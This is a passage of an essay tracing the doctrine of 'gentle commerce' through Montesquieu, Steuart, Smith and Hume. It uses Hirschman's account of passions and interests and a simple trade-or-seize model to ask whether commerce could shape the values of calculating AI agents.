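# Gentle commerce and calculating agents: would trade form the character of AI?

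## What did "passions", "interests" and "gentle commerce" mean?

In *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), the French jurist Montesquieu remarked that men are fortunate when their passions push them to be wicked but they have an interest in not being so. The remark sums up doux commerce (French for "gentle commerce"), the claim that commerce makes people and governments gentler and less violent. The economist Albert Hirschman put it at the front of *The Passions and the Interests* (1977) and built the book around it. Hirschman wanted to explain how the love of money, which Christian moralists had for centuries counted among the worst sins, had by about 1750 become something respectable writers recommended as a cure for violence.

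In that sentence, at least, Montesquieu was claiming that men still have wicked passions but something restrains them, not that commerce makes men good. To identify that restraint, we need to know what "passion" and "interest" meant to his first readers, since neither word meant quite what it means today.

### Why the passions frightened people

Passions were strong and erratic desires, such as the desire for glory, revenge or power. Writers usually included greed too. In 1650 the word lacked the favourable sense it has in job applications today.

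Seventeenth-century writers had good reason to fear the passions. France had been through more than thirty years of religious civil war, the Thirty Years War had wrecked much of Germany, and England fought a civil war in the 1640s. The most dangerous passions belonged to people who commanded armies. An older aristocratic ethic had treated the pursuit of glory as noble, but Hirschman describes how writers such as Thomas Hobbes, Blaise Pascal and the Duc de La Rochefoucauld discredited that ideal by making the hero's pursuit of glory look like vanity.

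Traditionally, preachers told people to master their passions, and writers of advice books told princes the same. Hirschman finds that by the seventeenth century many thinkers had lost faith in such instruction. Some doubted it on theological grounds, since Augustine had taught that the Fall damaged human reason along with the rest of human nature. Others had seen princes read the advice books and still fail to master their passions.

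The Scottish philosopher David Hume later gave the doubt its sharpest form, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason discovers facts and the connections between them. A man can learn through reasoning that a certain road leads to the town, but this moves him to act only if he already wants to go there. So reason alone can never start an action. It can't stop one either, because only an opposing desire can restrain a man who is driven by desire.

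If that is right, preaching is hopeless, but there are two other remedies. The first is for the state to repress the passions by force, which is roughly what Augustine and Calvin proposed. But this leaves the ruler's own passions untouched, and those were a large part of the problem. The second is to use one passion, called a countervailing passion, to restrain another. Francis Bacon compared this to hunting one beast with another, and Spinoza held that only a contrary and stronger emotion can restrain an emotion. Hobbes applied the idea to politics. He argued that the fear of death, the desire for a comfortable life and the hope of earning one by work incline people to make peace, and so counteract the passions that lead them to fight.

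In *Passions, interests, and society*, Force (2009) traces the principle back to the Augustinian tradition and adds that a passion can sometimes check itself. Hume's example was greed. People who want possessions soon notice that they will keep more of them under settled rules of property than when everyone grabs what they can, so their desire for possessions restrains them from taking other people's. Bernard Mandeville, author of *The Fable of the Bees*, thought governing consisted entirely of what he called the "happy contrivance of playing our passions against one another".

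A programme of setting passions against each other has to specify which passions should do the restraining and which need to be restrained. Otherwise, setting the lust for power against the thirst for revenge may make a tyrant calmer without making him less dangerous. According to Hirschman, the word "interest" supplied this missing distinction.

### From the interest of princes to the love of gain

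The most influential early text is a 1638 pamphlet by the Duc de Rohan, a French Protestant general, on the interests of the princes and states of Christendom. It opens with the line that princes command peoples and interest commands princes. Rohan added that a prince's advisers may deceive him, but interest "can never fail", in the translation given in *Rohan and interest of state* (1987). He set interest against the passions, arguing that disorderly desires, violent passions and superstitious opinions are bad guides in matters of state, and that a ruler should follow reason for the sake of interest (quoted in de Barros, *English Republicanism and the Concept of Interest*, 2021).

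Interest in the broad sense is the orderly, calculated pursuit of one's aims, whatever they are, and not specifically of money. Rohan, for example, thought England's particular interest was the advancement of the Protestant religion. On Hirschman's reading, the idea appealed to people because interest seemed to combine the motive force of passion with the foresight of reason.

De Barros notes that "interest" was originally a commercial term for the material compensation due in a money transaction, as it still is in banking. In English politics it then came to mean whatever concerned the state. At first it had a bad reputation because people associated it with unscrupulous princes, but it soon became a neutral term for running affairs to the state's advantage. Henry Hunt translated Rohan into English in 1640, and within a year a pamphleteer criticized Charles I for neglecting the true interest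 of England, by which he meant intervention on the Protestant side in Europe.

During the civil wars, people began using the word "interest" about everybody, not just kings. Royalists said the king's interest was the same as the kingdom's, and parliamentarians said the same of their own cause. In 1647 the journalist Marchamont Needham published a survey of what the king, the Presbyterians, the Independents, the City of London and the Scots each stood to gain. That same year, in the army's debates at Putney, Henry Ireton argued for restricting the vote to men with a "permanent fixed interest" in the kingdom, by which he meant land.

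Over the following decades the meaning narrowed further, until "interest" on its own commonly meant economic advantage. Hirschman guesses that this happened because the word had never quite lost its old link with moneylending, and because counting and weighing came more naturally to business than to most other parts of life. The word now had two senses. Interest in the narrow sense is the desire for material gain.

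Much of the case for commerce slid from one sense of "interest" to the other. Rohan had praised careful calculation. Once "interest" also meant money-making, that praise was extended to the love of gain, which moralists had for centuries called avarice and classed with the passions. Force describes the later political case for commerce, which Hirschman named after Montesquieu and the Scottish economist James Steuart, as combining two traditions, the reason-of-state writers' belief that self-interest is a reliable rule of conduct and the principle that one passion can check another. Adam Smith, by contrast, seems to erase the distinction between passions and interests.

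A king who invades his neighbour in a rage over an insult is acting on a passion. If he instead invades because he has counted the troops on both sides and worked out that the captured province will pay for the war, he is following his interest in the broad sense. Rohan could not have objected to this, since he wrote that interest always aims at expanding the state or at least preserving it. To conclude that princes will be gentle because they calculate, one needs a further premise about what they want or what they would lose by violence.

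### Predictable, constant and harmless

According to Hirschman, people hoped above all that a world governed by interest would be predictable. Rohan's line about interest never failing became an English proverb, which Needham took as the title of *Interest will not lie* in 1659. In it he went through the papists, the royalists, the Presbyterians, the army, Parliament and the City of London, among others, in search of England's true interest. The proverb meant that if I know what you stand to gain, I can work out what you will do without taking your word for it. Needham had by then written for Parliament, the king, the Commonwealth and Cromwell, so his own career could be read as evidence for the proverb or against it.

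A closely related merit of the love of gain was its constancy. Anger and love fade, and an ally who joined a war for glory may soon stop caring about glory, but the desire for money persists. Moralists had always condemned this desire as insatiable. Now its insatiability counted in its favor, because others could plan around a man who would still want money next year. Hume called avarice a universal passion that operates at all times and in all places.

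The remaining merit of moneymaking was that it seemed harmless. Samuel Johnson said in 1775 that a man getting money is about as innocently employed as a man can be. Hirschman suspects that such opinions were partly condescending, and that gentlemen readily thought trade harmless because they did not think tradesmen could do anything very important, for good or ill.

Predictability and constancy come with interest in the broad sense, because anyone who calculates steadily towards a fixed aim has them, including the king with the troop numbers. Harmlessness depends on the aim being mild, so at best it comes with interest in the narrow sense. Even interest in the narrow sense was not always harmless. Montesquieu admired England as the model of a trading nation, but he also thought that such a nation could be "sovereignly jealous" and suffer more from others' prosperity than it enjoyed its own,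 as Céline Spector shows in a dictionary entry on Montesquieu and commerce.

Eighteenth-century moral philosophers could defend money-making without condescending to it. Francis Hutcheson, who taught Adam Smith at Glasgow, distinguished calm desires from violent ones and considered a calm desire of wealth respectable. In his example, a man with this calm desire will reluctantly spend a great deal when a good bargain depends on it, while a miser driven by avarice cannot bear the expense. Only the calm man pursues money in a way that a partner could rely on.

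Hume adopted the distinction between calm and violent passions and stressed that a calm passion can be strong. A person feels a violent passion as a disturbance, though it may have little effect on action, while a calm passion may govern a whole life without being felt that way. On this view, strength of mind is the prevalence of calm passions over violent ones. This helps the case for commerce a good deal, because the countervailing passion has to be strong enough to win, but would itself be a danger if it were violent. Hume also thought that industrious occupations make the love of gain prevail over the love of pleasure, so a society with more merchants would have more of the calm passion.

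### How commerce came to be "doux"

"Gentle commerce" sounded less odd in French than it does to a modern ear, because "commerce" had a wider meaning. Spector reports that dictionaries of the period gave the word two senses: buying and selling, and communication among people, including the company they kept and the connections they formed. The second sense covered cultural exchange as much as material exchange, so one could have commerce with a neighbour or a lover without any money involved. Hirschman thinks that people probably first used "doux" ("gentle") to describe commerce in this social sense and then applied it to trade.

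"Doux" has no exact English equivalent. It can mean sweet, soft, mild or gentle, and the English version of Spector's entry also uses "docile". The merchant Jacques Savary was already applying the noun to trade in 1675, when he wrote in a handbook for businessmen that the exchange of goods makes for all the *douceur* of life. Montesquieu wrote in Book Twenty of *The Spirit of the Laws* that "everywhere that there is commerce, there are gentle morals", in the wording of a 2024 critical edition, but he does not seem to have used the phrase "doux commerce" himself. The French for "gentle morals" is *mœurs douces*, and *mœurs* includes customs and manners as well as morals.

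That chapter still drew on the wider meaning of commerce. Montesquieu wrote that trade had spread knowledge of how other nations live, that people had compared the customs of different nations, and that great good had come of it. On this account, merchants make people gentler by bringing news of other nations as well as goods.

The opposite of "gentle" in the chapter, however, is "ferocious" or "barbarian", so the word did not mean virtuous. Montesquieu held in the same paragraph that commerce softens barbarian morals and that it corrupts pure ones, as Plato had complained. A people could therefore become more *doux* and in some respects worse. The word also left out the people whom trade harmed. Hirschman finds it strange that the term caught on when the slave trade was at its height and much other trade was still violent.

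### "Some new clay"

Contemporaries saw a weakness in the proverb that interest will not lie, which is that people can misjudge their interest or fail to follow it. Rohan had already conceded that interest ruins states when rulers understand it badly. Hirschman quotes an English writer of the period who promised that anyone who knows a man's interest can judge his designs, provided that the man is prudent. The Marquess of Halifax, a statesman with long experience of the court of Charles II, thought this condition defeated the whole idea. He wrote that if men always followed their true interest, God would have to make mankind again out of "some new clay", because the old stuff had never yet produced so infallible a creature.

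Halifax was joking, but engineers now build agents that are not made of the old stuff. Some of these may come closer than any prince did to being a calculating agent, meaning one that consistently chooses what best serves its aims, which need not be selfish or commercial. Such an agent would suit Rohan and Needham very well, but it is less clear what commerce could do for it. If trade made people gentler by cooling their rages and teaching them to calculate, then an agent that calculates from the start has no rage to cool and needs no such lesson. Could trade still give it something else, such as a regard for honest dealing that would last even when it could cheat safely?

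An AI agent is a computer program in which a language model, a system that takes in text and produces text, chooses actions such as sending messages, running code or placing orders. It works over many steps towards a goal that somebody has given it. The model's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Its context is the text available to it when it acts, including any record of earlier dealings. Unless somebody retrains the model, an agent that has closed a thousand deals therefore has the same weights as when it started, and those deals can affect its behaviour only through the context.

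## How did Montesquieu, Steuart and Smith expect commerce to restrain people?

Montesquieu ends a short history of medieval moneylending, in Book Twenty-One of *The Spirit of the Laws*, by remarking that men are fortunate to have an interest in not being wicked. He was thinking of kings, who for centuries had robbed merchants whenever they needed money, and he wanted to explain why they had begun to stop. James Steuart and Adam Smith also thought that commerce had restrained powerful people, but each of the three explained it differently.

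### Wealth that kings could not find

The Church condemned lending at interest, so Christians left much of the business to Jews, and kings took the proceeds by extortion. Montesquieu gives the example of King John of England, who imprisoned Jews to get their money. One man who refused to pay had a tooth pulled each day for a week, and on the eighth day he handed over ten thousand marks of silver. John had no reason to stop, because the money was within his reach and a lender who fled would have to leave most of it behind.

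Montesquieu believed that Jews escaped such kings by inventing the bill of exchange. Historians now credit Italian merchants instead, but the argument doesn't depend on who invented it. Smith explained the device in his Glasgow lectures of the 1760s, which survive as student notes, the *Lectures on Jurisprudence*. A man in Glasgow who owes £100 in London pays a Glasgow banker the £100 and a fee, and receives a bill, which is a written order to a London merchant to pay the creditor, so no coins have to travel. Merchants sometimes paid 2 per cent for this service, although a carrier would take £100 to London for 15 or 16 shillings. A merchant afraid of his king would have paid far more, because he could buy a bill on Amsterdam, send it to a cousin there, and have his fortune out of the country before the king could seize it.

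Suppose a merchant is worth 10,000 crowns and pays the king 300 a year in duties. If the whole 10,000 is in a warehouse, a king who seizes it gains as much as he would get from thirty-three years of duties, and a king with a war to pay for won't wait that long. If the merchant keeps 9,500 of it in bills on foreign houses, the king can seize only 500, which is less than two years' duties. He also loses the merchant's future duties, and other merchants who hear of the seizure will take their business elsewhere. Even a king as greedy as John can see that he would lose money by it.

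Montesquieu concluded that princes had since been forced to govern more wisely than they would have thought to on their own. He thought sudden strokes of authority had proved clumsy, and that Europe was beginning to recover from Machiavellianism. Foreign exchange also discouraged princes from debasing their coins. A Roman emperor could put less silver in his coins and hope to get away with it, but by Montesquieu's time bankers compared coins from all over the world and marked down the bad ones. As Spector puts it, self-interest, rather than reason or virtue, regulates the passions of these princes.

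Montesquieu also reported a case in which the restraint failed. The Empress of Russia expelled the Jews because they had sent abroad the money of exiles in Siberia and of foreigners in her service. Russian subjects could not leave or send out their goods without permission, and Montesquieu thought bills of exchange incompatible with such laws. A ruler strong enough to close the border can therefore keep robbing people, though this makes the country poorer. Bills of exchange also didn't help people whose wealth was land. Smith observed in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) that a landowner is necessarily a citizen of the country where his estate lies, whereas an owner of stock is a citizen of the world and will leave if tax officials harass him.

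### Softer manners

The bill of exchange changes what a king can gain by violence. Montesquieu also claimed, in Book Twenty, that commerce softens manners, which would make people less inclined to violence, but he gave much less argument for this. Skornicki and Debray (2019), in *Après et avec Hirschman*, quote his full sentence, which says it is almost a general rule that wherever there are gentle morals there is commerce, and wherever there is commerce there are gentle morals. This would hold if commerce made people gentle, but also if gentle people took up commerce. Montesquieu evidently believed that commerce made people gentle, since he thought it softened barbarians.

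Hirschman says Montesquieu leaves it unclear whether commerce softens the people who trade or everyone who consumes the goods that trade brings. If consumption softens people, a duke who drinks coffee and wears silk would become gentler even if he never had to bargain politely with a stranger. The captain who shipped the silk might not, since he may never own any.

Montesquieu was more definite and less flattering about traders themselves. He wrote that the spirit of commerce gives people a sense of exact justice, which he contrasted both with robbery and with the generosity that makes people overlook their own interests. Where only the spirit of commerce moves people, he said, they sell each other even the small services that humanity requires. He gave Holland as his example.

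Hirschman called doux commerce a doctrine. He never claimed that anyone had worked it into a complete system, but he thought its supporters stated it openly and argued for it. Skornicki and Debray regard it as first of all a commonplace, a general principle on which people rest their arguments without defending it. Montaigne had already used the phrase to describe love and friendship. Because a commonplace adapts so easily to new purposes, they want historians to ask what each writer used it to justify and what it helped to conceal. Calling it a commonplace fits the sentence about manners well, but it fits the passage on the bill of exchange badly, because there Montesquieu says exactly what changed and why kings responded.

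### Steuart's watch

Steuart, in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy* (1767), thought that a commercial economy would restrain a prince even if the merchants stayed in the country. He compared a prince's authority in earlier times to a wedge, which can split timber or stone and be thrown aside and picked up again at will. Once the prince has established a modern economy, his authority comes to resemble a watch, which has only one purpose and is destroyed if anyone uses it for another or handles it with less than the gentlest touch.

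The modern economy is delicate because the people in it depend on each other. Suppose a prince seizes the stock of a large clothier. The clothier can't pay the wool dealer, the wool dealer can't repay his bank, and lenders all over the province start calling in their loans. The prince taxes all these people, so he loses much more revenue than the cloth was worth. Steuart also knew Montesquieu's argument, or had reached it himself, because he described a statesman who finds that private wealth "avoids his grasp when he attempts to seize it". He called the modern economy "the most effectual bridle ever was invented against the folly of despotism".

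Hirschman calls this a deterrence model. The prince may still wish to act violently, but he holds back because of what he would lose. He need not become milder, or even come to prefer money to glory, for the argument to hold.

But Steuart's argument does require the prince to understand the economy that Steuart compares to a watch. King John's successors would have learned about bills of exchange the first time they broke into a merchant's warehouse and found it empty. The damage Steuart describes spreads through several people's debts and may reach the treasury a year later, when the prince could blame it on something else, such as bad weather. The foolish princes Steuart was writing about could therefore damage the economy many times before they realized they were the cause.

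Steuart still wanted the prince to intervene at times. He also wrote that modern states are like watches that continually go wrong and need a workman to set them right. Gallagher (2025), in *The Jacobite Groundwork of James Steuart's Political Economy*, traces this side of his thought to his politics. Steuart had joined the Jacobite rising of 1745, which tried to put the Stuart family back on the British throne, and he probably wrote the manifesto that Charles Edward Stuart issued from Edinburgh that October. It attacked the national debt and promised that the king would govern for the good of the people. After the rising failed, Steuart went into exile. He began his major book in France in 1748, the year Montesquieu published his.

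Gallagher finds that Steuart's finished work calls for a strong state that would set a floor under wages, watch over employment and make taxes fall mainly on the rich. Steuart wanted the law to subordinate every class equally, but he expected private interest to obstruct this. In a 1769 essay he called private interest "the great spring of all actions in political life" and complained that each class pursued its own interest and overlooked the one it shared with the others. He accepted that a powerful sovereign might abuse his position, and said the sovereign should therefore be "bridled".

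Hirschman's reading of Steuart's watch comparison still holds, but Gallagher's evidence suggests that the restraint covers fewer actions. It has to stop a prince from plundering his subjects while leaving him free to tax the rich, move workers between trades and correct old abuses at somebody's expense. Plunder can look like these policies from the outside, and a greedy prince has every reason to describe it as one of them.

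### Keeping the watch safe from the people

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, who published *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* in the same year as Steuart's book, feared that commerce would make despotism easier. People who have grown rich have more to lose, so they may accept a despot who promises order. Ferguson warned that a government that interrupted trade as little as possible could be nearer to despotism than people imagined, because citizens who valued it for keeping order would stop defending their liberty.

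The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville came to a similar view in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). He wrote that a nation that asks nothing of its government except order is already, at heart, a slave to its own comfort, and that the man who will put it in chains may appear at any moment. In his view, such people look after their business so closely, believing that this serves their interest, that they neglect the main business of remaining their own masters.

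Hirschman turns this against Steuart. If the economy is a delicate watch, crowds and voters can damage it just as princes can. A ruler can then use the argument for restraining himself to justify restraining everybody else, and he will probably prefer to use it that way. This objection seems right. Steuart and Montesquieu both assumed that the prince was the dangerous party, so they never had to ask what would happen if a prince used their argument to defend the economy against his subjects.

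Tocqueville thought people could pursue self-interest without ending in servitude. According to Hess (2016), in *Passions, doux commerce, interest properly understood*, he admired how Americans gradually persuaded each other that it was in everyone's interest to be good, without trying to abolish individual interest. They did this in places such as the townships of New England, where people took a direct part in government and saw the results. On this account, people learn a better kind of interest mainly by running a town together, and it's doubtful that buying and selling alone could teach it.

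### Diamond buckles

Smith's best-known story about commerce and power, in Book Three of *The Wealth of Nations*, is about feudal lords. A great lord in a country without trade receives far more corn and cattle than his family can eat, and he can buy nothing with the rest. So he feeds a thousand retainers, who obey him and fight for him in return. His tenants depend on him almost as much. The king's judges can do little in his district because they have no army to match his.

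Once merchants arrive with things to buy, the lord can spend his whole surplus on himself. Smith says he gives up what would have kept a thousand men for a year, and all the authority that came with keeping them, for a pair of diamond buckles. His money still supports jewellers and their workmen, but a jeweller has hundreds of customers and doesn't depend on any one of them, so he won't fight for any of them. To buy more, the lord dismisses his retainers and raises his rents. His tenants agree to pay only if he gives them long leases, which mean they no longer need to obey him either. The lords end up trading their power for trinkets "fitter to be the playthings of children than the serious pursuits of men", and can no longer obstruct the courts or disturb the peace.

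In Smith's account, commerce also brings peace, but Hirschman points out that Smith reverses the older argument. Montesquieu's king gives up violence because he sees where his interest lies, whereas Smith's lords fail to see their long-run interest in keeping their power and lose the means of violence through a childish passion for finery. Smith insists that the lords acted only from vanity and the merchants only for profit, and that neither group had any idea of the great change they were bringing about.

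This route to peace therefore works only on people who calculate badly. A lord who thought ahead would have worked out what a thousand armed men were worth to him and sent the merchant away, or he might have taken the buckles and kept the men.

Smith didn't expect the same thing to happen to kings, either. He called the violence and injustice of rulers an ancient evil with scarcely any remedy. In the *Lectures*, he also sometimes describes peace as a cause of commerce rather than its result. He told his students that under the feudal system all ranks oppressed the merchants, who could not protect what they earned from "rapine and violence". Wealth therefore began to build up only after feudal government had fallen. If commerce needs a fair amount of peace before it can begin, it can't fully explain that peace.

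### How Smith merged the passions with the interests

Commerce can restrain the passions only if interest is separate from them, and Smith gave up this separation. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), he asked why people struggle so hard to get rich when a labourer's wages can supply the necessities of nature. He answered that they want other people to notice and approve of them. The rich man enjoys his riches because they draw the world's attention, and the poor man is ashamed of his poverty because nobody looks at him. So for Smith, people pursue wealth mostly out of vanity, which is itself a passion.

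Hirschman concludes that if ambition, the love of power and the hunger for respect can all be satisfied through money, they all push in the same direction as the desire for gain. In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith writes that "the private interests and passions of individuals" direct their capital to the most useful employments, as though "interests" and "passions" meant nearly the same thing. But if the love of gain is largely vanity in another form, a politician can't use it as an independent force to restrain vanity.

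So Smith saw little need for the political argument that had excited Montesquieu and Steuart. Force calls its absence a peculiar feature of Smith's thought. Smith defended commerce mainly because it made nations richer. He thought each person's effort to better his condition was strong enough to overcome a hundred foolish laws, so a country could grow richer without its king first behaving better.

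Hess gives a more hopeful reading, in which Smith still believed in a kind of doux commerce. Smith thought that people learn as they grow up to judge themselves as an impartial spectator would. Hess argues that Smith meant commerce to take place among people who had already learned this from their families and schools and who lived under decent laws. They could then channel their passions through interest, properly understood, to everyone's benefit. If so, commerce depends on good character and does not have to produce it. This reading usefully corrects the picture of Smith as a prophet of greed, but Hess goes too far in saying that Smith never used "interest" pejoratively. Smith warned that the interest of the dealers in any trade always differs in some respects from the public's, and is even opposed to it.

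### Twenty contracts a day

Hirschman (1982) later said that his book had stressed statecraft more than the character of citizens. But near the end of the *Lectures* Smith asked how commerce affects the manners of ordinary people. "Whenever commerce is introduced into any country," he said, "probity and punctuality always accompany it." By these he meant dealing honestly and keeping promises on time. He thought the Dutch, the most commercial nation in Europe, were the most faithful to their word, with the English far behind them and the Scots behind the English.

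Smith denied that national character explained why the Dutch kept agreements more faithfully than the Scots. He thought a Scotsman was by nature as capable of keeping an agreement as a Dutchman, and just as self-interested, but the Dutch made agreements more often. A dealer "is afraid of losing his character", by which Smith meant his reputation. If he makes twenty contracts in a day, he can't gain much by cheating on one of them, because he will lose the others if he even appears to cheat.

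Suppose the dealer makes a shilling on each of his 20 daily contracts, which comes to a pound a day, or about £300 in a working year. A trick that brings in £5 would earn him a week's honest profit but risk years of it. Smith thought a prudent dealer would even give up something he had a right to if claiming it might look suspicious. But people who seldom deal with each other can gain more by one smart trick than they lose by the damage to their reputation.

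Smith's evidence that frequent dealing makes people more honest was the behaviour of ambassadors. Nations make treaties with each other only two or three times in a century, he said, and their representatives cheat and are proud of it. France had had a bad name in Britain since the time of Louis XIV without suffering for it at all. If states had to negotiate once or twice a day, as merchants do, they would have to be more careful. Smith's explanation attributes the difference between merchants and diplomats to how often they make deals, which implies that if they exchanged jobs, each would soon behave like the other.

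A few minutes earlier, Smith had told the class about London stockjobbers, who bought and sold government stock for delivery at a later date. The law refused to enforce these bargains, but the dealers kept them anyway, because a man who didn't keep his credit would be called a "lame duck" and soon be out of the market. Gamblers paid their large debts for the same reason. This is good evidence that reputation can enforce bargains when courts won't. But Smith also said that the stockjobbers spread false news of victories and invasions to move prices. A dealer who paid his debts punctually might still lie about the news, presumably because a rumour is much harder to trace than an unpaid debt, and so less likely to lose him business.

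Smith suggests only at the end of the passage that commerce might do more than make people fear the consequences of cheating. When most people in a country are merchants, he says, they bring probity and punctuality into fashion. A fashion can spread to people who make two contracts a year and have little to fear from cheating. Smith does not say whether they would still follow it if they were sure nobody would find out.

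### What commerce did to courage

Smith then turned to the drawbacks of commerce. It divides labour so finely that a man may spend his life making the seventeenth part of a pin and have few ideas about anything else. In Birmingham, parents sent boys of six or seven to work for threepence or sixpence a day when they should have been learning to read. Commerce also "sinks the courage of mankind", because war becomes a trade for a few specialists and everyone else forgets how to fight.

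Smith's proof was the rising of 1745, in which four or five thousand badly armed Highlanders occupied the improved parts of Scotland without resistance from the inhabitants. They then marched into England and, he thought, would have seized the throne if a standing army had not stopped them. Steuart had been with them in Edinburgh, advising their prince. Smith said that two hundred years earlier such an attack would have roused the whole nation. The gentleness that commerce produces therefore makes a nation a more tempting target for less gentle neighbours.

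A commercial country can hire soldiers, but Smith thought that they behaved well out of fear of their officers. In the recent war, he said, 800 Prussians had held a pass for a whole day against several thousand Austrians, and nearly all of them deserted that night. Honour or love of country would have kept them there after dark, but they left when their officers could no longer see them.

### The Dutch in Java

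The Dutch whom Smith described kept their word in Amsterdam, but Karl Marx wrote in *Capital* (1867) that in the East Indies they kidnapped people on the island of Celebes to work as slaves in Java. They trained men to do the kidnapping and held the young captives in secret prisons on Celebes until they were ready to be sent to the slave ships. Marx ironically exclaimed "Sweet commerce!" after reporting that the population of Banjuwangi, a Javanese province, fell from more than 80,000 in 1750 to 18,000 in 1811.

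Smith's reasoning can explain both the honesty of Dutch merchants at home and the company's coercion abroad. A merchant in Amsterdam was careful because the people he might cheat could refuse to deal with him again. A villager locked in a cell by the company's agents had no such choice, and his opinion of the Dutch did not affect the price of pepper. Nor could he protect himself with bills of exchange, which let merchants move their wealth out of a ruler's reach.

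A defender of doux commerce could reply that massacre and kidnapping are crimes, not commerce. Voltaire made a similar division. *Doux Commerce and the "Commercial Jew"*, a conference paper, contrasts the wholesome commerce he saw in people like himself with the grasping kind he attributed to others, and finds that Montesquieu never believed in a pure version that needed defending. The reply may apply to some of what happened in Java, but it fails for the Atlantic slave trade, in which merchants bought and sold people on credit, insured them, and had good reason to be punctual with each other. Steuart had set the matter aside by announcing that he would discuss only the political economy of free nations.

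Smith thought slavery was bad business. A slave works only from dread of punishment and has no reason to invent anything, since a master who hears him suggest an improvement will call him a lazy rascal. Smith told his students that free workers could have cultivated the West Indian islands at less expense, but that sugar was so profitable that the planters could bear the extra cost. In *The Wealth of Nations* he attributed their choice to pride. A man loves to domineer and is mortified when he has to persuade his inferiors, so he will generally prefer slaves to free workers wherever the law allows it and the work is profitable enough. On Smith's account, the profits of commerce let the planters indulge a passion against their own financial interest.

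## Which of these effects require a change of values?

A king who leaves merchants alone may fear losing their taxes, may no longer want to plunder them, or may have come to think plunder wrong. The merchants are equally safe in each case, at least while business is good, so the eighteenth-century writers seldom had to say which they meant. But the king's reason matters a good deal to anyone asking whether commerce would restrain a different kind of agent, such as an AI.

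Fear of losing tax revenue is an example of deterrence, in which an agent refrains from violence or fraud because it would lose more than it would gain. Deterrence does not change the agent's values. In calming, violent desires weaken and a person pursues gain steadily. Character change means coming to value fair dealing for its own sake, so that the agent still deals fairly when it could gain by cheating.

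### Sorting the old arguments

Most of the detailed arguments are about deterrence. Montesquieu argued that bills of exchange left the king less to seize, Steuart that a delicate economy made seizure more destructive, and Smith that a dealer was afraid for his reputation. Smith said outright that self-interest regulates the actions of every man.

Smith explained ordinary crime in much the same way in his lectures on "police", a word that then covered a city's cleanliness, security and food supply. In AdamSmithWorks' *Part II*, an online text of those lectures, he compares Paris, where the regulations filled several volumes and hardly a night passed without a killing, with London, which had two or three simple rules and three or four killings a year. He blamed the difference on servants. The Paris nobility kept far more of them and often dismissed them, and those left without wages or a trade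 turned to robbery. Smith called commerce "the best police for preventing crimes" because it paid common people well, and nobody would be mad enough to rob on the highway when he could earn a better living honestly. The mechanism he describes requires only good wages, not a change in character, although his remark that nothing corrupts mankind so much as dependency sounds like a claim about character.

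Hutcheson and Hume meant calming when they recommended a calm desire of wealth, and it is central to Hirschman's account of interest taming the passions. In Hume's psychology, a new passion may destroy a contrary one or merely overrule it, leaving the old passion in place. A duke whose love of money has overruled his love of revenge still wants revenge, and he may pursue it in a year when there is no money to be made. Overruling is therefore a form of deterrence, because the duke holds back only when revenge would lose him money.

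The evidence for character change is thinner. Montesquieu's remark that commerce softens manners could mean that it calms people or that it changes their character, and calming fits better because he contrasted "gentle" with "ferocious". His sense of "exact justice" is a stronger candidate for character change, because a shopkeeper who really had it would give the right change to a blind customer. So is Smith's remark that a nation of merchants brings probity into fashion. He added that cheating there is "odious as it is rare", which suggests that people hate it more when they seldom meet it. A dealer in such a country might stay honest because his neighbours would despise him for cheating, which is deterrence again, or because he would despise himself, which would be a change of character.

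Smith's feudal lords don't belong under any of these headings, because commerce took away their means of violence and left their wishes alone.

### Trading or seizing

A small model makes the differences easier to see. Suppose an agent trades with the same partner in rounds and earns a profit of r each round. In any round, it can instead seize the partner's goods. It then gets a one-time gain g plus a satisfaction v, but loses that round's profit and all future trade with the partner.

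The satisfaction v is whatever the agent gets from the act apart from the goods, measured in the same units as the profit. Revenge and glory make it positive. Smith noted that people in the *Odyssey* ask Ulysses, as an affront, whether he is a pirate or a merchant, and that merchants were despised, since a pirate at least had military courage. A pirate captain in that world had a positive v even if the cargo was poor. An agent that dislikes robbing people has a negative v. If v is −30, the agent would give up 30 units of profit to avoid committing the robbery.

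The discount factor d is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much the next round counts compared with this one. If d is 0.9, a profit of 10 in the next round counts as 9 today, the one after that as 8.1, and so on. The whole future of trade, including the present round, is then worth r + dr + d²r + … without end. Multiply that sum by d and subtract the result from the original, and everything cancels except the first r. The sum therefore comes to r/(1 − d), and the agent keeps trading if

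r/(1 − d) ≥ g + v.

We can compare three agents who differ only in v, with d at 0.9 and g at 60. At this d, trade is worth ten times r.

| Agent | v | Value of seizing | If r = 10 (trade worth 100) | If r = 5 (trade worth 50) | Lowest r at which it trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passionate | 50 | 110 | seizes | seizes | 11 |
| Calculating | 0 | 60 | trades | seizes | 6 |
| Fair-minded | −30 | 30 | trades | trades | 3 |

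When r is 10, the passionate agent gives up trade worth 100 for goods worth 60. Its arithmetic is correct, since revenge is worth another 50 to it. It can also be deterred, but only by a higher r. Once r reaches 11, even this agent leaves its partner alone. The men whom Montesquieu called fortunate are passionate agents with enough at stake to deter them.

When r falls to 5, because a harvest fails or the trade moves to another port, the calculating agent seizes too, although nothing about the agent has changed. It may have dealt honestly for twenty years, and its partner may have concluded that it was honest. For Smith's dismissed servants in Paris, r was even lower, at about zero. The fair-minded agent keeps trading when r is 5, because seizure is worth only 30 to it and trade is still worth 50.

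Calming lowers v from 50 to 0, which turns the passionate agent into the calculating one. This makes a difference whenever r is between 6 and 11. One could call that a change of values, since the agent has stopped wanting something. But the agent has lost a desire to do harm without gaining any desire to be fair, so calming does not supply the fairness a partner may need.

Pity and shame are passions too, so if commerce cools all strong feelings alike, it may also turn the fair-minded agent into the calculating one by raising v from −30 to 0. When r is 5, this change causes a seizure that would not otherwise have happened. Montesquieu's complaint about paid kindnesses in Holland suggests he had seen something similar. Whether calming people makes them safer therefore depends on which passions they had before.

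### Anger and the future

Passion can also make a person seize goods without adding to the satisfaction he gets from seizing them. A man in a rage may get no pleasure from revenge but stop thinking about next year, which in the model lowers his d. If it drops from 0.9 to 0.4 while r stays at 10, trade is worth 10/0.6, or about 17, and he seizes goods worth 60 even though his v is 0. By the next morning his d is back at 0.9, and he can see that he gave up trade worth 100 for goods worth 60.

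Even a fair-minded agent would seize in that state, since 30 is more than 17. A moderate concern for fairness doesn't protect a partner from an agent that no longer considers the future.

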